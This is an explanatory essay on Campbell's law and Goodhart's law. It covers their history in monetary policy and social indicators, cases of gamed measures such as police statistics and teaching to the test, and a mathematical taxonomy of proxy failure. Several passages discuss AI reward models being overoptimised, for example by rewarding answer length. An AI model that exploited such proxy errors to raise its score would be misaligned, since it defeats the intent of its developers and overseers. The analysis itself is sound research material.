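# Campbell's law and the causal variants of Goodhart's law in social decision systems

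## Indicators, goals and the origin of the two laws

Campbell's law and Goodhart's law are closely related claims about what happens to a number when people use it to make decisions. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell wrote about social indicators, such as school test scores, and argued that using an indicator heavily in decisions corrupts both the indicator and the activity it measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary statistics and argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government tries to use it to guide policy. Both claims date from around 1970. People now apply them to universities, police forces, hospitals and AI systems that learn by maximising a score.

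Suppose a city's education authority wants children to learn, and to still remember what they learned ten years later. It can't observe this directly, so every spring it sets a test, averages the marks for each school, and uses the averages to decide which schools get extra money and which head teachers lose their jobs.

Learning is the *goal* (G), which is what the authority really wants. The average mark is the *proxy* (M, for measure), which stands in for the goal. A proxy that measures a social process, as this one does, is also an *indicator*. The authority is the *decision-maker*, meaning whoever acts on the proxy; papers also use regulator, institution and jury. The heads and teachers are *agents* because they respond to how the authority uses the marks. An organisation or an AI system can also be an agent.

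The authority might pick the twenty schools with the highest averages and send new teachers to train there. This is *selection*, which chooses among schools as they are without changing them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write selection as a threshold. Each possible state of the world, s, has a true value G(s) and a measured value M(s). The decision-maker does not fully know G(s), so it instead admits the states where M(s) is at least some cutoff c.

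*Intervention* means acting on a variable to change its value. A school that coaches its pupils for a test intervenes, and so does a teacher who corrects their answer sheets after the test. Intervening can stop a variable from depending on whatever used to determine it. Once the teacher has corrected the answers, for example, the mark no longer depends on what the pupil knew.

### Three causal graphs, one correlation

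A *causal graph* is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to any other it directly influences. Suppose the authority has records from years when test results had few consequences, and they show that children who knew more also scored higher. At least three causal graphs are consistent with those records.

- **G → M.** Children who have learned more can answer more of the questions.
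- **M → G.** A high mark gets a child into an advanced class, and the child learns more there.
- **G ← X → M.** Some third factor X, say a calm home with helpful parents, makes children learn more and also makes them good at sitting tests. No arrow joins learning and marks.

All three drawings can produce the same correlation between G and M, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose G, M and X each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and every arrow represents a straight-line effect with bell-shaped random noise added. If learning causes marks, M = 0.6G + noise. If marks cause learning, G = 0.6M + noise. If X causes both, G and M each equal about 0.775X plus their own separate noise, which gives a correlation of 0.775 × 0.775, or about 0.6. The correlation is also 0.6 in the first two cases.

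| Drawing | Correlation of G and M | Average G among children selected for M = 2 | Average G after someone sets M to 2 | What raises both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G → M | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | Raising G |
| M → G | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Raising M |
| G ← X → M | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | Raising X |

Under these assumptions, the records of G and M look the same whichever drawing is true, and a bigger sample does not help distinguish them. An authority that only selects children by their marks does not need to know which drawing is true, because children with a mark of 2 average 1.2 on learning in all of them. But an authority that gets people to raise marks does need to know. If marks give access to better classes, a higher mark brings more learning. In the other two drawings, raising a mark directly brings no more learning.

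Those two drawings still call for different policies. If learning causes marks, lessons that improve learning will also raise marks. If home life causes both, those lessons won't change marks, and only a change in home life will move both together. Real schools presumably combine all three causal patterns, which makes the authority's job even harder.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives a more everyday example. Sales of wedding rings in April correlate with weddings in June and, for the sake of argument, with births a year or so later. A government that wants slower population growth therefore restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, so the births happen anyway. Ring sales and births were correlated because couples' plans led to both, but the government acted only on the rings.

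### Goodhart's remark in Sydney

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and began to set targets for the quantity of money, which looked more manageable than inflation itself. Each country tended to choose the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil prices and a property crash could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England at the time, gives this short first-person account in *Goodhart's law* (2018).

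At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart offered "Goodhart's Law", the claim that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and has said that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The British regularity that failed was the demand for money. Economists at the Bank had equations that predicted how much money people and firms would hold, given real incomes, prices and interest rates. They did this for a narrow measure, M1, which leaves out savings that customers deposit for a fixed time, and for a broad one, M3, which includes them. (The M in these names stands for money, not for the proxy.)

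In a 1974 Bank research paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted the equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than forecast in nine of the ten, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, too large to attribute to ordinary noise. For M1, only two errors were that large. Over the whole period, M1 rose by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

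The banking system had changed. In September 1971 a reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished the ceilings on bank lending and the clearing banks' agreement to fix interest rates among themselves. These banks began to compete for large deposits, and firms moved money into accounts that now paid well. By the end of 1972, firms and other private holders had increased their certificates of deposit, a tradable kind of large deposit, from about £420 million to £1,470 million. Hacche added the interest rate on these certificates to the M3 equation, which improved its fit but did not explain all of the earlier errors.

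At times in 1972 and 1973, large companies could borrow from a bank at one rate and deposit the money at a higher one, and M3 grew each time they did so. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, stands by his judgement at the time that much of the growth in M3 was "artificial" and meant little for the real economy. The Bank made matters worse by requiring banks to lodge "special deposits" with it, which were meant to leave them short of funds. In this case the attempt at control did help to break the pattern, because the requirement further narrowed the gap between lending and deposit rates and made it more attractive for companies to borrow money and redeposit it.

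Goodhart had partly anticipated this. In February 1971 he told colleagues at the Bank in writing that M3 would be misleading after the reform, because money would move into it for reasons unrelated to the wider economy, and he urged them to watch M1 instead. The advice reached the Treasury in a much weaker form, and Goodhart reports that the change to M1 did not happen.

This episode differs from the usual picture of Goodhart's law, in which somebody announces a target and everybody games it. According to *The 1981 Budget*, the Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced an M3 target in July 1976, a year after the Sydney conference. The government had looser objectives for M3 before then, but the companies on the round trip wanted the interest and were not trying to meet those objectives or fool anyone about them. The old pattern had depended on a particular set of banking rules and ended when they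 were removed. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, reports a broader version of this argument, in which the steady relationship between money and income was itself a by-product of financial regulation.

Taken literally, the 1975 sentence is also too strong. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* quotes a counterexample from the economist Noah Smith. Populations that washed their hands more had less infectious disease, and the correlation has persisted even after governments pushed hand-washing through laws and school lessons. In the terms of the drawings above, the arrow ran from hand-washing to less disease.

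### "When a measure becomes a target"

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Strathern was rewording a version by Keith Hoskin, who wrote in a 1996 work on the history of accountability that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. She used examinations as an example, writing that the more everyone expects a good result, the less the result distinguishes between candidates.

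The new wording covers far more ground than monetary policy, and it drops something. Goodhart spoke of a regularity, a relationship between two quantities, and of using one to control the other. Strathern's sentence mentions only one quantity. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks that this loses the point. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and also targets it, and the temperature remains a perfectly good measure of what the thermostat is for. The number of smallpox infections is a very good measure for someone trying to eliminate smallpox. On his reading, Goodhart's problem arises when policy-makers cannot observe what they care about and aim at something they believe to be related to it. (He has the wrong kind of money, though. He writes of M0, the monetary base, where the Bank's own papers point to M3.)

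Davies is right about what Goodhart said, but his remedy of targeting the goal itself removes only part of the difficulty, as he more or less admits when he calls gaming a wider problem. A health ministry may care about infections themselves, but it sees reports of them, and a district officer who will lose a post over an outbreak has a reason to report fewer. This underreporting is closer to Campbell's worry than to Goodhart's.

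### Who was first, and who was earlier still

Jeffery Rodamar argued in the statistics magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell has priority, because versions of Campbell's law date from 1969, six years before Goodhart's Sydney paper. Campbell's best-known wording comes from a 1976 paper, which would put him second. Manheim and Garrabrant say only that Campbell "arguably" came first. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says more firmly that the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell before Goodhart. That seems fair given the dates, and nobody in this dispute suggests that either man borrowed from the other.

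V. F. Ridgway described the general problem before either Campbell or Goodhart. Ridgway's 1956 paper, "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements", went through cases in which single measures, multiple measures and composite scores had each harmed the organisation using them. In one case, which Martin lists in a summary of the paper, superiors at a public employment service judged interviewers by the number of interviews they held, a number they could raise without finding anyone a job. Ridgway also noticed that a measure can change behaviour without a reward attached. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway argued that staff are likely to read even a figure that managers collect purely for information as a statement of what matters in the job, and to act accordingly.

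The other closely related idea is the Lucas critique. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in economic data result from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy in force. A change of policy therefore changes the patterns, so economists cannot rely on the old ones to predict the new policy's effects.

Steele finds Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, because economists can respond to Lucas by modelling how people make decisions, including how they would react to a new policy. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart grants that his remark had no such theory behind it but considers it rather more general than Lucas's critique. Authorities that have set themselves a target want to be seen to meet it, and they may change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate, to claim success.

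There are now four views of the problem. Campbell's view concerns people and institutions under pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by mechanism into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, treats gaming as a move that the decision-maker can foresee and plan for, and a causal version of it aims to distinguish gaming from real improvement. These views differ on which of the four kinds of failure strategic classification captures, how much distortion researchers have measured in practice, whether better rules or better institutions protect an indicator, and which failures matter most for AI safety.

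## Campbell's view: use corrupts the indicator and the process it measures

Campbell wanted governments to measure the effects of their programmes far more often than they did, and most of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) is about how to do this well. Near the end, he put two "pessimistic laws" into one sentence. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

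*Indicator corruption* means the number stops being informative, while *process corruption* means the activity behind the number gets worse. In the education authority's schools, a teacher who corrects answer sheets after the test corrupts only the indicator. If another teacher drops history and music to make time for test practice, every mark is genuine but the children get a worse education. An inspector who looks for erasures could detect the altered answers but not the dropped lessons.

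Corrupting the process usually corrupts the indicator somewhat too. In the class that only practises for tests, marks rise while general learning falls, so the marks become a worse guide to learning. But the indicator can be corrupted without the process, because a teacher who alters answers may still teach as well as ever.

### Campbell's cases

Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal", and he stated the laws only for "the U.S. scene". When he presented a version of the paper in Hungary in 1974, he left his listeners to judge how far America's political problems would arise in their countries.

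Campbell began by comparing Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Elections had elaborate safeguards against fraud, while the census had few, and those were easy to evade. Yet the public distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, and Campbell thought the public was right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. For decades, politicians had even neglected their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each census.

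This example concerns only indicator corruption. It is useful because it compares a heavily used number with a lightly used one in the same city, but it compares how much people trusted the numbers, not how accurate they were. The trusted census missed many young Black men, an error that presumably had little to do with how anyone used the figures.

Police clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that the police count as solved, show both effects. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick studied them by riding in squad cars with detectives in a west coast American city. In a review of Skolnick's 1966 book *Justice Without Trial*, published under the same title, Becker explains that the police could clear a crime without convicting anyone, as long as they were satisfied that somebody they had arrested was responsible. Detectives' promotion, prestige and income could depend on the rate.

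Suppose a district has 100 reported burglaries and clears 20 of them, a rate of 20%. If officers fail to record 20 of the unsolved complaints, or file them under a vague heading that does not count, the rate becomes 20 out of 80, or 25%. This corrupts the indicator, and Campbell noted that it is hard to check because nobody else records the complaints. If detectives instead persuade a burglar they have caught to confess to another 20 burglaries, the rate doubles to 40%.

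Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could receive a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. Someone with nothing to confess could expect harsher treatment. The effort to count more burglaries as solved had therefore changed how the justice system punished people, which is process corruption. The false confessions also corrupted the indicator, because each one caused a burglary to be counted as solved when the real culprit might still be free.

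Richard Nixon's campaign against crime put pressure on the crime rate. Campbell concluded that the campaign mainly affected the statistics, because police failed to record some crimes and moved others into less serious categories. He relied partly on an early version of *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974), which is about how police manipulated crime statistics in response to pressure. This is close to pure indicator corruption because, on Campbell's account, little changed except the figures.

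Campbell also mentions government employment offices where managers rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. Staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming". The service got worse even though the placements were real, and the number of placements became a poor guide to how well an office served people who struggled to find work.

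Campbell's clearest case comes from Texarkana, Arkansas, where in 1969 the school system hired a private firm to teach children who were doing badly and tied the firm's fee to how much their test scores rose. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*, early news of success prompted a federal anti-poverty agency to start its own experiment, which involved six firms and 18 school districts and cost about $6 million. The Texarkana results later came into doubt when officials learned that the firm had been "teaching to the tests".

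The contractors had been teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. They argued in their defense that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Most people found this scandalous, but Campbell reports that they disagreed about coaching children on similar questions from other tests. He thought that achievement tests may be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that once scores become the aim, the tests lose this value and the teaching suffers too.

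Campbell also reports rumours of subtler tricks in such programmes. Testers could give the first test in a way that kept scores low, making later gains look bigger. Or a programme could accept only the children with the lowest first scores. Part of a very low score is usually bad luck, so these children would tend to do better the next time even without teaching.

Examples from the Soviet Union led Campbell to suggest that the problem "may be a universal one". The total value, total weight and number of goods a factory made had each been a useful summary of its output before Soviet planners used them as targets. A factory with a target for value would make a single product to avoid stopping to change its tools. A nail factory would make its largest nails to meet a target for weight, and its smallest to meet a target for the number of items. The country ended up with too much of some goods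 and too little of others that it badly needed. Even if every factory reported its output honestly, the targets corrupted both the indicators and production itself. Campbell took these examples from reviews of Soviet industry published in the 1950s, and he gives no figures for the damage.

His last case is the body count in Vietnam. Early in the war, American and South Vietnamese forces gave estimates of enemy casualties that were unbelievably large and impossible to verify. The American military then adopted a more cautious measure, counting only the bodies the enemy left on the battlefield. Commanders began to judge battalions by this count, which gave soldiers the new goal of having bodies to count. Guerrillas could be men or women of many ages, so it was often unclear who was an enemy.

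Campbell blamed this pressure for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the massacre of villagers at My Lai, and wrote that Calley was "merely engaged in getting bodies to count". "Merely" is hard to accept, and Campbell offers no evidence about Calley's motives. But his general point about the measure is good. Counting bodies made it harder to invent enemy deaths, but it could not stop soldiers from killing people in order to count them. In Campbell's view, the pressure both made the count less valid and corrupted the way soldiers fought.

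### Indicators as votes

Campbell thought some official statistics, such as the unemployment rate, had become so regularly used in political decisions that they resembled votes. People who stand to gain or lose from an election try to sway voters, and some stuff ballot boxes. He expected the same to happen to opinion surveys once governments used them to judge local services. Political organisations would tell residents how to answer, somebody would find an equivalent of ballot-stuffing, and people would exaggerate their complaints.

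The comparison also suggests a remedy, because societies have long experience in protecting elections. Campbell (1991) described the protections in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, which dates from 1971. Secret ballots protect voters from retaliation. Lists of eligible voters and signed records of who has voted make it harder to vote twice. Watchers from competing parties guard against false ballots, and officials keep the records so that a challenger can demand a recount. Campbell thought these rules were probably sufficient if vigorously enforced. Elections went wrong when, for example, dead people stayed on the lists or the supposedly competing watchers all belonged to the same party machine. He doubted that further precautions would help.

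The comparison has a limit, which Campbell came close to stating himself. An election is still valid after a fair campaign to sway the voters, but a measurement may not be, so an indicator can be corrupted without anyone acting improperly. Campbell imagined a community group handing out sample questionnaires with detailed advice on how to answer. He thought this was perfectly proper electioneering, yet it could "play havoc with a time series", since the answers might change because of the group's campaign rather than the service.

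### Programmes and persons

Campbell urged evaluators to refuse to assess individual administrators, teachers, students or welfare recipients, and to evaluate only policies and programmes that other places could adopt. He proposed, for example, that pupils write an annual report on their school's programme but not on their teachers.

One of his reasons was that a finding about one head teacher is of little use elsewhere, while a finding about a way of teaching reading might help many schools. He also thought the restriction morally right. And he confessed that he recommended it partly out of "cowardice", since administrators and clients can sabotage an evaluation and will try to if their careers or interests are at stake. This fits his law, because people have less reason to interfere with a number when their jobs do not depend on it.

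But it is difficult to evaluate programmes without also evaluating persons. Campbell pointed out that in American politics an evaluation of a programme becomes an evaluation of the agency that runs it and of its directors. Directors have often had to exaggerate what a programme will do to get it started, so even a good programme falls short of its promises. Campbell suggested that politicians should commit themselves to a problem instead of a particular solution. They could try one policy for five years and switch to another if it failed. He doubted this advice as early as 1971, because a politician who admits to being unsure must compete with others who sound certain. Restricting evaluation to programmes is also of limited help to an education authority that has to decide which head teachers to keep.

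### Campbell's proposals

Campbell wanted researchers to study which arrangements help people discover corruption and then build them into institutions. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator had exposed the coaching. In a later experiment with private teaching contractors in Seattle, the teachers' union acted as a watchdog, and it presumably had a strong motive to find faults.

The 1971 paper contains more detailed schemes. Two contractors could each run half of a large study as they saw fit, which Campbell thought might add 25% to 50% to the total budget. Outsiders could get access to the data and publish their own analyses. A government institute could employ 20 to 50 people to write dissenting reports. Researchers who lost their jobs could receive another year's salary so that they would be freer to disagree.

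These schemes mostly protect against indicator corruption. A second, independent count of Soviet nails would only have confirmed that the factory had met its target. Another of Campbell's recommendations is more useful against process corruption. He wanted evaluators to collect the judgements of staff, clients and their families, and community observers. If these judgements contradicted the numbers, evaluators should treat the numbers as suspect until they understood why the two disagreed.

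Campbell also proposed studying indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. The census is an odd choice, because he had just attributed its good reputation to how few people used it in political decisions. If he was right, the institutions that produce it may never have faced much pressure. The cost-of-living index is a better example, since he said it already had a recognised role in decision-making.

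Campbell assumed, as many others did, that several indicators would be safer than one, provided that everyone recognised each as imperfect. He acknowledged that Ridgway doubted this. As Martin explains, Ridgway was concerned that people facing several measures must judge for themselves whether the gain from extra effort on one outweighs the loss on the others. A composite score removes the need for that judgement by giving each measure a weight, but when the US Air Force used one, the results included lower morale and antagonism between crews.

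Campbell seems to have been thinking of evaluators, and Ridgway of employees. An evaluator with three imperfect measures of a programme can compare them and notice when they disagree. An employee whose manager uses the same three measures has three numbers to raise, and may still neglect anything they don't cover.

### A pressure of unknown size

Campbell's view is most convincing as a claim about stakes. If people's jobs or money depend on a number, and they can influence the record or the work behind it, some of them will do whatever raises the number most easily. This can happen under very different political systems, even if nobody lies. Campbell's view also allows for safeguards that work, because he says only that the indicator comes under pressure to be corrupted, and institutions can sometimes resist that pressure.

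Let *u* be how heavily a decision-maker relies on a proxy M. As *u* increases, Campbell expects M to become less informative about the goal G, and G to end up lower than it would otherwise have been. He doesn't give the size of either change, a mechanism for working it out, or a unit for *u*. For example, publishing a school's marks and paying its teachers a bonus for them are both uses of an indicator, but an authority couldn't use his account to estimate how much more damage to expect from the bonus.

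Campbell was less certain about the direction of the effect than his law suggests. In 1971, he wrote that when officials know their records will affect public decisions, they may keep them better, or they may keep them more defensively and with more bias. To find out, he proposed an experiment in which researchers would regularly visit half of the government agencies with regional headquarters in Chicago and copy their records. After a year, they would compare the quality of these records with those at the unvisited offices. He admitted that this might seem foolish, but it would have allowed researchers to estimate the size of the effect, which his anecdotes could not.

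Sidorkin (2016), in *Campbell's Law and the Ethics of Immensurability*, makes a similar complaint. Everyone agrees that such corruption sometimes happens, but the important question is whether it happens most of the time, and remedies are hard to design without a theory of why it happens. Campbell's cases cannot show how common it is, because he chose them to illustrate the problem. Undiscovered corruption and indicators that heavy use did not corrupt would both be less likely to appear in such a collection.

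The cases also differ in how the indicator becomes distorted. A police officer who hides a complaint changes the record, whereas a contractor who accepts only the children with the lowest scores benefits from an error already in the test, without changing the record or the children. Campbell classed both as corruption, but there is little reason to expect the two distortions to be equally large or to have the same remedy.

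## The taxonomy, first half: failures caused by selection

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, published a post that sorted such distortions by how they arise and described at least four ways a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant expanded the post into their 2018 paper, which adds several subtypes. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation. Optimisation here means anything that pushes towards high values of the proxy.

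Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failure. The education authority can suffer from both by picking the schools with the highest marks, even if no school reacts. Causal failure requires somebody to intervene, and adversarial failure requires an agent with a different goal.

The definition is about a relationship and does not mention harm. Much of the later argument over these two failures comes from that choice.

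### Regressional failure

The simplest imperfect proxy is the goal plus random error, M = G + noise. Suppose learning varies between schools with an average of 0 and a variance of 4, and the test adds independent noise with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, both following normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical spread is 2 points for learning and 1 for noise. The marks then have a variance of 5.

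One school scores M = 5. Part of this is learning and part is probably luck, since lucky schools are more common near the top of the list than elsewhere. The best estimate splits the mark in proportion to the two variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula, which for averages of zero becomes:

expected G = M × variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of noise)

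For this school, that is 5 × 4/5 = 4, and the remaining point is luck. If the authority tested the school again with fresh noise, it should expect a mark of 4.

The same arithmetic can be used to calculate how much Campbell's contractors could gain by accepting only the lowest scorers. If individual children's scores behave like this, a child who scores −5 has an expected G of −4, and so on average gains a point on the next test.

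Even so, the authority should pick the school with the highest mark. Expected learning is 0.8 × M, so it rises with the mark. A school with a mark of 5 has an expected G of 4, and one with a mark of 4 has an expected G of 3.2. The school with the lower mark is better in about 26% of such pairs, but the authority can't tell which pairs those are.

This depends on the noise being about equally large at every school. A small school averages the marks of fewer pupils, so luck affects its average more. If its noise has a variance of 4, a mark of 6 gives an expected G of 3, and the authority should prefer the larger school that scored 5.

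Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure the most fundamental kind because no inexact measure can avoid it, but a better test shrinks it. With half the noise variance, the school that scored 5 would have an expected G of about 4.4.

### Extremal failure

Extremal failure can occur without noise. The decision-maker learns how M and G are related among ordinary cases, then selects cases so far from ordinary that the relation no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

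The decision-maker may have oversimplified the relation between the proxy and the goal, which "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" calls model insufficiency. Say the authority uses weekly hours of homework, M, as its proxy for the goal, G, and the true relation is G = M − 0.05M². It surveys schools that set between 0 and 2 hours. In that range the squared term never exceeds 0.2, so the authority reasonably settles on G = M. It then searches the whole country for the schools that set the most homework. At 16 hours its formula predicts a G of 16, but the true value is 3.2, lower than the 5 it could have had at 10 hours. The same formula held throughout, and sufficiently precise data from the original survey could have revealed the curve.

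Gao and colleagues give an example from AI. Programs that score a chatbot's answers learn from human preferences. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, these programs may keep rewarding length well after it stops improving the answers.

The other possibility is a change of regime, where the relation between M and G is different at high values. Suppose G = M for marks up to 10, and G = 20 − M beyond that. Perhaps good teaching can take a school to 10, and only schools that have dropped everything except test practice score higher. A school with M = 18 then has G = 2, the same as a school that scored 2 and much lower than one that scored 10. The authority could not foresee this from schools below 10, however much data it collected, because the correlation there is perfect.

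Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a change of regime is milder than the school example, in which each further point of M lowers G by a point. Their formula sets G equal to M plus one constant below the boundary and M plus a different constant above it. G can drop at the boundary, but it then rises with M again, so hard enough selection could make up the loss.

Their examples involve wind speed. A gauge may read too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so readings near its limit go with more damage than the usual relation between readings and damage predicts. Wind speed also changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so even someone who has correctly learned the relation at low altitude will make wrong predictions higher up.

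### Can noise alone do harm?

Garrabrant considered regressional failure by far the most benign of the four. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doubts that noise produces a Goodhart effect at all. His *Constructing Goodhart* looks for a model in which pursuing something close to the true objective gives worse results than not optimising. He argues that noise doesn't provide one, because under a wide range of assumptions, selecting harder on G + noise still brings more G on average. He concludes that there is no Goodhart effect without "some much more substantive assumptions".

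This disagreement is partly about words, since Manheim and Garrabrant require only that the relationship collapses, whereas Wentworth requires a worse result. There is also a mathematical reply, which concerns the *tail* of the noise, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

If school A has G = 1 and school B has G = 0, selection raises learning only to the extent that A is more likely than B to clear the cutoff.

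- **Normal noise** with a standard deviation of 1: A is about 17 times as likely as B to clear a cutoff of 3, and about 290 times as likely to clear a cutoff of 6. Raising the cutoff makes A's advantage grow without limit.
- **Exponential noise** with an average of 1: A is 2.7 times as likely to clear either cutoff. Raising the cutoff changes nothing.
- **Power-law noise**, where the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³: A is 3.4 times as likely to clear a cutoff of 3, 1.7 times at 6, and only 1.03 times at 101. Raising the cutoff gradually turns selection into a lottery.

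Power-law noise is *heavy-tailed*, which means that large errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Normal noise is light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an error independent of it. If the error is exponentially distributed, the average goal of the selected cases rises as selection gets stricter, then levels off. It levels off at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1. If the error follows a power law, the average goal rises, then falls sharply and returns to what it would be without selection.

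On the way down, the correlation between M and G among the selected cases becomes negative. A higher G still adds to M, but a case with a lower G needs a larger error to be selected, and with power-law noise, the larger the error needed, the further the average error exceeds it. With the noise above and a cutoff of 11, schools with G = 1 need an error of at least 10. Those that clear the cutoff have an average error of 15, so their average mark is 16. Schools with G = 0 need an error of at least 11, and those that clear the cutoff have a higher average mark, 16.5.

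El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures shouldn't be applied everywhere, because they come from cases where the goal has an upper limit and the error has a thick tail. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail too, though a thinner one than the error's, stricter selection became counterproductive in their example only at around the top one in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top.

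Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explain the difference by how a very high M is most likely to arise. Normal distributions fall off so fast that fewer than 1% of the cases more than 4 standard deviations above average are also more than 5 above it. A very high M is therefore most likely to come partly from the goal and partly from noise. With heavy tails, it is most likely to come from one extreme value. If the noise has the heavier tail, that value will almost always be noise.

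*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the formal version. If the noise is independent, each further point of error is ever harder to get, as with normal noise, and the goal has no upper limit, selection can raise the goal as far as the decision-maker likes. If the noise is heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal of the selected cases returns to where it started.

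One reader of the 2023 post objected to calling an outcome "catastrophic" when it is only as bad as not selecting. Thomas and Kwa answered that they were echoing "catastrophic forgetting", a term for AI systems losing an old skill while learning a new one. The reader has a point that also bears on Wentworth's challenge. If the noise is independent, a higher G can never make a case less likely to clear the cutoff, so the selected cases can't have a lower average G than the whole population, however heavy the tail. With heavy tails, a decision-maker can select too hard and lose everything gained, but this isn't the worse-than-no-selection result that Wentworth asked for.

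It may also take a great deal of selection to reach the downturn. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports simulations that pick the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates. With normal noise, the chosen candidate's true value kept rising with the number of candidates. With Laplace noise, which has exponential tails on both sides, there was no real downturn. It did turn down with the heavier-tailed versions of Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution whose tail can be made heavier or lighter. With a much lighter-tailed version it was still rising at 512, although the theory predicts a downturn eventually. An authority that chooses among a few hundred schools might never see it. (In AI training, where the selection is far harder, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports a similar rise and collapse.)

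### Lost correlation is not lost value

Return to the schools with a variance of 4 for learning and 1 for normal noise, and suppose the authority becomes steadily choosier.

| Schools selected | Correlation of M and G among them | Average M | Average G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.64 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Top 1% | 0.53 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Top one in a million | 0.35 | 11.1 | 8.9 |

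The correlation falls because the selected schools have similar marks, so the differences between them are increasingly due to luck. It approaches zero, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that it does so extremely slowly. Average learning in the selected schools keeps rising. An official who looked only at the best schools would conclude that the test had become useless, even though it was used to find them.

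Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, this is a Goodhart effect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) names it separately as one of four outcomes that depend on what happens as the cutoff rises.

| Outcome | What happens among the selected cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | M stays correlated with G, and average G approaches its maximum | The goal has a heavy tail and the error a light one |
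| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but average G still approaches its maximum | Normal goal, normal error |
| Weak | Average G stays below some level short of its maximum | Independent exponential or power-law error, with a goal between 0 and 1 |
| Strong | Average G approaches its minimum | Large errors that occur mainly where G is low |

The meanings of "strong" and "weak" have changed since 2024, so the two papers are easy to misread together. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called the law "strong" when the correlation among selected cases turned negative. Their power-law example counts as "weak" under the later paper's definitions, because the average value of the goal only returns to its starting point. The later definitions are more useful to a decision-maker because they depend on what happens to the goal itself.

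Majka and El-Mhamdi also allowed the normal error to be correlated with the goal. With variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation, average G rises by about 0.8 for each point added to a high cutoff. If the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities move together) is 1, so that better schools tend to get luckier errors, the increase in G per point falls to about 0.71. With a covariance of −1, the increase is 1. The outcome is benign in all three cases.

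### When the error depends on the goal

Outside the normal case, dependence between error and goal can change the result completely, and real errors are rarely independent. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post pointed out that smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but would not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. An error like this comes from a different kind of situation, which independent noise describes poorly.

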